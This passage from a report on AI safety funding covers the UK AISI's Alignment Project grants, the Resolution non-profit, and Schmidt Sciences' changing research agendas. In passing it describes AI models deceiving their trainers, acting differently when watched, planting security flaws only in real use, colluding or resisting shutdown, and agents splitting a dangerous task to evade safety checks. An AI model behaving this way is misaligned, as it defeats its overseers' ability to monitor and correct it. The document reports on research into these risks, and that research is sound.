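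Some of the original worry is hard to express in this form. The theorem describes an equilibrium, in which neither system can do better by changing its strategy, and actual training may never reach one. AISI also listed systematic human error as a major problem. If human judges share a bias, adding more judges won't average it out, and we may learn little about a real debate from a proof that assumes a sound judge. So debate could still be unsafe to rely on even if one of AISI's questions is answered correctly.

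AISI said it had deliberately chosen areas that the AI safety community "currently underrates". That is questionable for debate, which Wentworth gave as an example of work that easily keeps its funding. AISI admitted that many of the alignment questions concerned debate and oversight largely because its own teams and collaborators had worked on them. AISI's claim is easier to accept for the approaches from economics and cognitive science. The complexity list also includes other work that originated on forums, including a conjecture connected with the Alignment Research Center's research. The conjecture is roughly that any outrageous-looking coincidence in mathematics has an explanation.

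### The first awards

In February 2026 AISI announced the 60 projects and said that new partners had raised the total funding to £27 million, an average of around £450,000 per project. The winners come from eight countries, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*. AISI described three of the projects to illustrate the range.

LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, is developing Scientist AI. It tracks where web data came from and how trustworthy it is, so that the model can separate fact from opinion and is less likely to absorb bad behaviour from human writing. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The researchers train the checker to have as little agency as possible, on the theory that a system with few goals of its own has less reason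 to deceive. People could still misread the exchange, or the words might not reflect what the components compute. Bengio also advises the Alignment Project. Under AISI's published procedure, advisers have no role in scoring proposals, and AISI considers conflicts of interest from the first review onwards.

Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who study how rules and information shape behaviour. They and their colleagues are modelling how an AI system adapts to a user's preferences over time. They are also working on "memory design", in which a developer decides what an AI agent remembers. This may change the agent's incentives. Memory design has no close human equivalent, because an employer cannot make an employee forget a conversation.

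Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. Many parameter settings can fit the training data, and it is hard to predict which one a standard optimiser will reach. Silverstein and a colleague developed Energy Conserving Descent, an optimiser whose path through the possible settings follows a known probability distribution. Silverstein and Ganguli will test it at a meaningful scale and study whether researchers can use it to steer training away from simple, misaligned solutions towards more complex, aligned ones. This is directly relevant to the worry in Hubinger's 2019 paper, because a deceptive model and an honest one might fit the same training data equally well.

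*CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four more projects, each with an award from the Canadian research organisation CIFAR worth C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* (Stanford MS&E) describes another two at Stanford.

| Lead researcher | University | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Zhijing Jin | Toronto | Game-theoretic guarantees for groups of AI agents |
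| Linglong Kong | Alberta | Whether corrective training works on models that resist it |
| Yonatan Kahn | Toronto | Simulated physics data for testing theories of how models learn |
| Bei Jiang | Alberta | Estimating failure rates too low for ordinary tests to detect |
| Ben Van Roy | Stanford | A mathematical model of how training produces a dangerous, misaligned system |
| John Duchi | Stanford | The data an agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences |

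Kong's project is meant to address deceptive alignment, among other problems, and Jiang's project deals with failures so rare that applying the 3/n rule would take an impractical number of tests. Both researchers are statisticians applying familiar tools to a question that much of the SLES programme did not address.

Eight of these nine projects have university leads and one belongs to a non-profit. They are not a representative sample, because AISI picked its three examples for variety and the other two announcements come from institutions publicising their own researchers. The nine projects suggest that AISI reached people well outside the forums, but they can't show what share of the money went to non-profits that grew out of those forums.

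### The missing second round and Resolution

In February, AISI promised a second round in summer 2026, and its *Our priority research areas* page still gave that as the expected date in March. By August, AISI had changed the notice on its *The Alignment Project* page to say that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026 but expected to run further academic grant programmes. It did not give a reason or name a replacement.

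Several of the people behind the project left AISI during the same year. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving describes joining as a research director in April 2024 and later becoming chief scientist. Irving was leaving for family reasons and planned to return to the San Francisco Bay Area, start an alignment non-profit and keep advising AISI. The essay does not mention the Alignment Project or its second round, so the timing alone is not evidence that the departures affected the project.

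*Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported the launch of the new organisation in June under its first name, Sequent. Now called Resolution, it brings together researchers from AISI's alignment team and Timaeus. Its founders, including Irving, announced it on the Alignment Forum.

Resolution has since received a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution says that $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on its hiring and its need for computing power. The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, not much faster than the ten weeks or so that AISI had planned between its application deadline and its last decisions. The funders differed more in how widely they spread their money. At the exchange rate OpenAI used, the Alignment Project's £27 million is about $36 million, so this single philanthropic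 grant was worth more than four times as much as all 60 of the project's awards together.

Resolution's founders argue for concentrating research in one organisation. They want 40 to 80 staff within two years, working on several lines of theory and experiment and using AI to automate much of the research. They admit that none of these lines is very likely to succeed alone, but they expect a partial result in one to fill a gap in another. They argue that if separate organisations exchange ideas only every six months and superintelligence arrives within a few years, there will be very few exchanges before it is too late.

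This is a reasonable objection to giving short grants to 60 scattered teams, though it depends on the founders' timeline. It also assumes that the useful people would join, and an economist at Yale or a statistician in Alberta seems much more likely to accept a grant than a job at a non-profit in Berkeley. The founders acknowledge that Resolution may also worsen the shortage of experienced alignment researchers by hiring them while taking on few people who still need much mentoring. Resolution plans to use a small part of the grant to fund researchers elsewhere.

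## Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme

Schmidt Sciences is a private philanthropy, like Coefficient Giving, but it runs its AI safety programme much as a science agency would, with a published agenda, open calls and outside reviewers. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wendy Schmidt founded it in 2024. Within two years it was funding a good deal of the work that its first AI safety agenda had ruled out.

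### A science of testing

Schmidt Sciences acknowledged in its draft agenda *SAFE-AI* (September 2024) that nobody had an agreed list of properties that would make a language model safe. Researchers kept producing benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), but few had a clear scientific basis and new models quickly outgrew them. The foundation wanted to know what makes a test trustworthy.

One part of this was assurance, meaning how much confidence a test result justifies. Certified robustness, which the foundation singled out as promising, shows what a strong assurance looks like. It is a guarantee that small changes to an input won't change a model's answer. One method for image classifiers adds random noise to a picture many times and takes the most common answer. If that answer comes up with probability p, which must be above one half, then no alteration smaller than R can change the result:

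R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and R is a distance between two sets of pixel values. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16. The guarantee is useful because pictures with close pixel values look much the same. Adding "not" to a prompt is a small change that can reverse its meaning. It therefore isn't obvious what an equivalent guarantee for a language model would be.

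Schmidt Sciences also asked about contamination, where a model's training data includes the test questions or close paraphrases of them, so that a high score partly reflects memorisation. Another question was whether results from small or openly available models carry over to the largest ones. This matters a lot to universities, since few can afford to experiment at that scale.

The foundation ruled out five kinds of research:

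- **Red-teaming**, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. The foundation regarded this as valuable engineering, not basic science.
- **Socio-technical research**, including ethics, policy and governance. It thought these subjects hugely important but left them to separate grantmaking.
- **Conventional formal verification.** It doubted that these methods could yet establish interesting safety properties of the largest language models. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) also planned to fund such work.
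- **New methods for making models safer**, such as machine unlearning, which removes knowledge from a trained model. It expected some of these to come out of the testing research anyway, and others to become relevant later in the programme.
- **Catastrophic risk**, including biological weapons, hacking ability, and models that copy themselves or acquire resources. It gave no reason for this one.

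The last exclusion ruled out work on the concern behind most research agendas that began on forums. Researchers could study whether a test was sound, but they could not build tests for the outcomes that people on the forums feared most.

### The first awards

Schmidt Sciences announced 27 projects, averaging about $370,000 each, in *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025). The grantees held quite different views of AI. They included Yoshua Bengio; Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon, who sits on OpenAI's board; and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*. OpenAI provided access to its models, and Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety provided computing power.

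Kolter set out to study why an attack developed for one model often works on others, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program*. Another project, presumably Bengio's, was to build a guardrail as a step towards what became LawZero's Scientist AI.

Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists a project called "Formal Verification of Software", which probably doesn't breach the 2024 rules despite its name. The project appears to belong to Evan Miyazono of Atlas Computing, and Schmidt Sciences' *Evan Miyazono* describes a tool for writing and checking formal specifications of computer code. A specification states precisely what a program must do. For a sorting program, it might require that the output contain the same items as the input, in ascending order. People could then use the specification to check code that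 an AI system wrote. The foundation's doubts about verifying enormous models don't apply here, because people would be verifying the program, which may be short. ARIA's programme has moved in a similar direction, and its *Safeguarded AI* now gives the aim as closing the gap between how fast AI agents write software and how well anyone can verify it.

"Benchmarks for AI Agents and Cybersecurity" is much harder to reconcile with the rules. Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, planned two sets of tests of whether AI agents can break into websites and other web systems, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Daniel Kang*. The foundation had named "cyber-security capabilities" among the subjects it would not fund, and these tests measure those capabilities, though one could argue that such a break-in falls well short of catastrophe.

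Other awards went to projects that seemed to fall at least partly under other exclusions. The 2024 agenda had excluded both human and automated red-teaming, but Kang's colleague Bo Li proposed a virtual environment with advanced red-teaming algorithms (Adams, 2025, *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*). Huan Sun's project aims to defend agents that operate a computer against attacks (Ohio State, 2025, *Data Science Spotlight*), so it is at least partly a method for making AI safer. The titles "Formalizing Prompt Injection Defenses" and "Tracing and Eliminating Harmful Capabilities Across Model Generations" suggest that those projects are too.

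The agenda was only a draft, and Li's environment also fit its request for automated testing. Still, the foundation seems to have applied its exclusions loosely. This probably let in some good projects, but it was unfair to anyone who took the list literally and didn't apply.

### Models that reason before they answer

The next call, in spring 2025, was about inference-time compute, the computing power a model uses while working on an answer rather than during training. Models that reason at length use a lot of it. Schmidt Sciences' *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm* (2025) offered up to $500,000 for projects of 12 to 18 months. Applicants chose the problem themselves, with 500 words to name the most critical safety problem or opportunity that such models had created and explain how they would tackle it.

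Schmidt Sciences now wanted ways to make models safer as well as ways to test them. It also relaxed two of the old exclusions. Catastrophic risk and conventional formal verification were out of scope only if they were unrelated to inference-time compute, and the same applied to "broad alignment theory".

The programme has listed 20 projects from this round. Many concern the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers. People can monitor a model by reading this text, but only if the text reflects how the model reached its answer. To test this, a researcher might change one step and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model may not have relied on that step. Vasilis Syrgkanis of Stanford and Andrew Ilyas of Carnegie Mellon are trying to make these explanations more accurate, according to Stanford MS&E's *Vasilis Syrgkanis receives Schmidt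 Sciences Science of Trustworthy AI award*.

Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington received $300,000 to study when language models, like people, reason towards a conclusion they already favour, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026). Atlas Wang's project aims to remove sensitive knowledge from a model's reasoning as well as its final answers, according to UT Austin's *Wang Receives Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*. The foundation had excluded this kind of work, called machine unlearning, by name less than a year before the call. Another project studies "Hawthorne effects", the tendency of people, and perhaps of models, to behave differently when they know someone is watching, which is close to the forums' worry about deceptive alignment.

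### The three aims of 2026

Schmidt Sciences did not mention misalignment in its 2024 agenda, but the idea appears in almost every part of its next one, *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026). The 2026 agenda defines a system's goal as whatever the system reliably steers towards across contexts, as shown by its behaviour under pressure or distribution shift. An academic can accept this definition without believing that a language model wants anything.

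The first aim is to characterise and forecast misalignment. Schmidt Sciences distinguishes two sources of it. One is specifying the wrong objective, as when a company trains an assistant on users' ratings and users reward flattery. The other is a model learning the wrong goal even though the objective is right. If users reward only helpful answers, the training data may still not distinguish "be helpful" from "win approval", and the model may learn to win approval. The foundation wants researchers to find signs of such misalignment inside a model and to learn which training measurements predict later misbehaviour. It also asks whether risks grow smoothly with a model's abilities or jump.

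The second aim covers measurements and interventions that generalise. A test of honesty has construct validity if it measures honesty rather than, say, the ability to recognise an honesty test. It has predictive validity if the score predicts what the model does in real use. Schmidt Sciences also wants tests that stay informative after developers start training models to pass them, and interventions that change what a model has learned, not just what it says.

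Researchers can study both problems with model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave in a known way. One example is the hypothetical coding model that plants security flaws only in real use. The proposal to study it would have a fair chance of NSF funding, but it is closer to the centre of Schmidt Sciences' agenda.

The third aim is scalable oversight, which Schmidt Sciences calls amplified oversight. AISI had asked complexity theorists for proofs about debate, but Schmidt Sciences thinks most of the work so far has been theoretical and wants experiments. In a typical experiment, two strong models debate a question before a weaker judge. The judge doesn't know the right answer but the researchers do, so they can measure how often the judge gets it right as the gap in ability between the debaters and the judge widens. However, the method is meant for questions whose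 answers nobody knows, and success on questions with known answers may not carry over to them.

This aim also includes risks from groups of agents. For example, several agents might each do a harmless-looking part of a dangerous task, so a safety check on any one of them finds nothing wrong.

The exclusions changed along with the aims:

| Excluded in 2024 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Only ad hoc attacks with no connection to a science of robustness are out |
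| Socio-technical research | Policy and governance are still out; fairness and bias work must address the agenda's questions |
| Conventional formal verification | No longer on the list |
| New methods for making models safer | Part of the second aim, though safeguards such as input and output filters are out |
| Catastrophic risk | Only direct tests of dangerous capabilities that need security clearance or dangerous materials are out |

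Schmidt Sciences also excludes projects exclusively about interpretability, because it has a separate pilot programme for them. It excludes work on watermarking as well, which is the subject of one of the better-known results from the NSF's programme.

### Four citations from the forums

Most of the dozens of works the agenda cites are ordinary machine learning papers, but a few came from the forums or from people close to them. The agenda cites the 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues in a question about how goals form inside a model, and gives mesa-optimisation as one possible route. It doesn't use the term "deceptive alignment", but it includes a question about when training produces "strategic compliance", which is much the same concern.

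The cited 2022 post *Simulators*, by the pseudonymous forum writer Janus, supports a rival explanation. Janus argued that a model trained to predict text is better understood as simulating many characters than as one agent with its own aims. An apparent goal might then belong to a role that the prompt called up. Such a goal should disappear when the prompt changes, while a goal built into the model should survive. Telling such mechanisms apart is a main scientific objective for Schmidt Sciences, so this forum dispute has influenced the agenda.

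One of the agenda's questions about oversight during training comes from the 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge by Paul Christiano and two colleagues at the Alignment Research Center. It appears alongside more familiar questions about human and AI judges.

The last of the four is *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), in which Jan Kulveit and colleagues, including Krueger, argued that people could lose control of their economies, cultures and governments bit by bit as AI replaces them, even if no system ever tries to seize power. Schmidt Sciences seeks interventions that preserve human agency, and suggests measuring how much better a person performs when working with an AI. That seems a poor measure of the original concern, because every worker in such an experiment might do better with AI while society came to need workers less.

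### Who can get the money

Schmidt Sciences posted the 2026 call and its agenda on LessWrong. Awards last one to three years and come in two tiers: up to $1 million, and $1 million to more than $5 million. Schmidt Sciences says it is most interested in ambitious proposals for the larger tier, where it gives priority to projects that are the lead investigator's main work.

Researchers in any country could apply, but independent researchers needed an institution. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions*, the recipient had to be a US charity or the equivalent elsewhere. A new non-profit could apply without this status if it obtained it by the final stage of selection. Companies could take part but not lead. The foundation excluded research meant to advocate a particular policy or law.

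The programme usually pays through one-year gifts, which involve less paperwork than a normal grant, and renews them if the project makes progress. This is easier for a small non-profit to manage than AISI's payments in arrears, though a second year is not guaranteed. Overheads may not exceed 10%, a low limit for many universities.

The foundation's staff and external reviewers judge proposals on fit with the agenda, rigour, potential impact, feasibility, the team and cost. Some of them know the safety field well. According to Schmidt Sciences' *James Fox*, Fox, who leads the programme, was previously research director of the London Initiative for Safe AI, a centre that houses safety researchers from universities, companies and non-profits. A copy of the programme's page on the grant-search site Granted AI also lists advisers from OpenAI and Open Philanthropy. The copy may be out of date,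 and it's not clear from it whether the advisers help choose projects.

The foundation's list of common weaknesses in proposals includes benchmarks without a credible argument that they measure the right thing, and failure to explain what people would learn if the project didn't work. The second point partly answers Wentworth's complaint about funders. Alice might have been able to explain what her failure would rule out, but she would still have needed to propose concrete experiments or analyses.

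### Later calls and results

In June 2026 Schmidt Sciences joined Google DeepMind, ARIA, Google.org and the Cooperative AI Foundation in a further funding call worth up to $10 million, announced in Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026). The call funds research on large populations of AI agents that belong to different owners. The maximum award is $300,000 or $1 million, depending on the tier, according to the University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others*.

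Much of Schmidt Sciences' agenda, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, is about building realistic simulations in which researchers can safely watch agents collude or resist being shut down as a group. Watermarking is eligible as a way of tracing an output to the agent that produced it. Conceptual work is eligible only if it has a technical element or a plausible route to use, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation. Google DeepMind's part in the call raises the same question about influence as Anthropic's part in the Alignment Project.

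Schmidt Sciences also joined the Alignment Project and contributed to the AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes as mainly an initiative of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI with philanthropic partners. It awarded a separate AI2050 fellowship to Adam Gleave of FAR.AI. *Adam Gleave Named Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Early Career Fellow* describes a project in which one team builds models with hidden behaviours and develops tools to find and remove them.

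The foundation had promised decisions on the main 2026 call by the summer. In September its programme page still listed only the 47 projects from the two earlier rounds, although it may have told the winners privately. Without their names, outsiders cannot check whether the much broader agenda has led to different grants.

The results of the earlier grants are also hard to trace. Kang's group has produced CVE-Bench, a test of whether agents can find and exploit real software vulnerabilities, and MATS's *Daniel Kang* reports that governments and leading AI companies use it. CVE-Bench closely matches the subject of Kang's grant, but it isn't clear that Schmidt Sciences paid for it. If it did, one of the programme's most widely used results is on a subject its first agenda ruled out.
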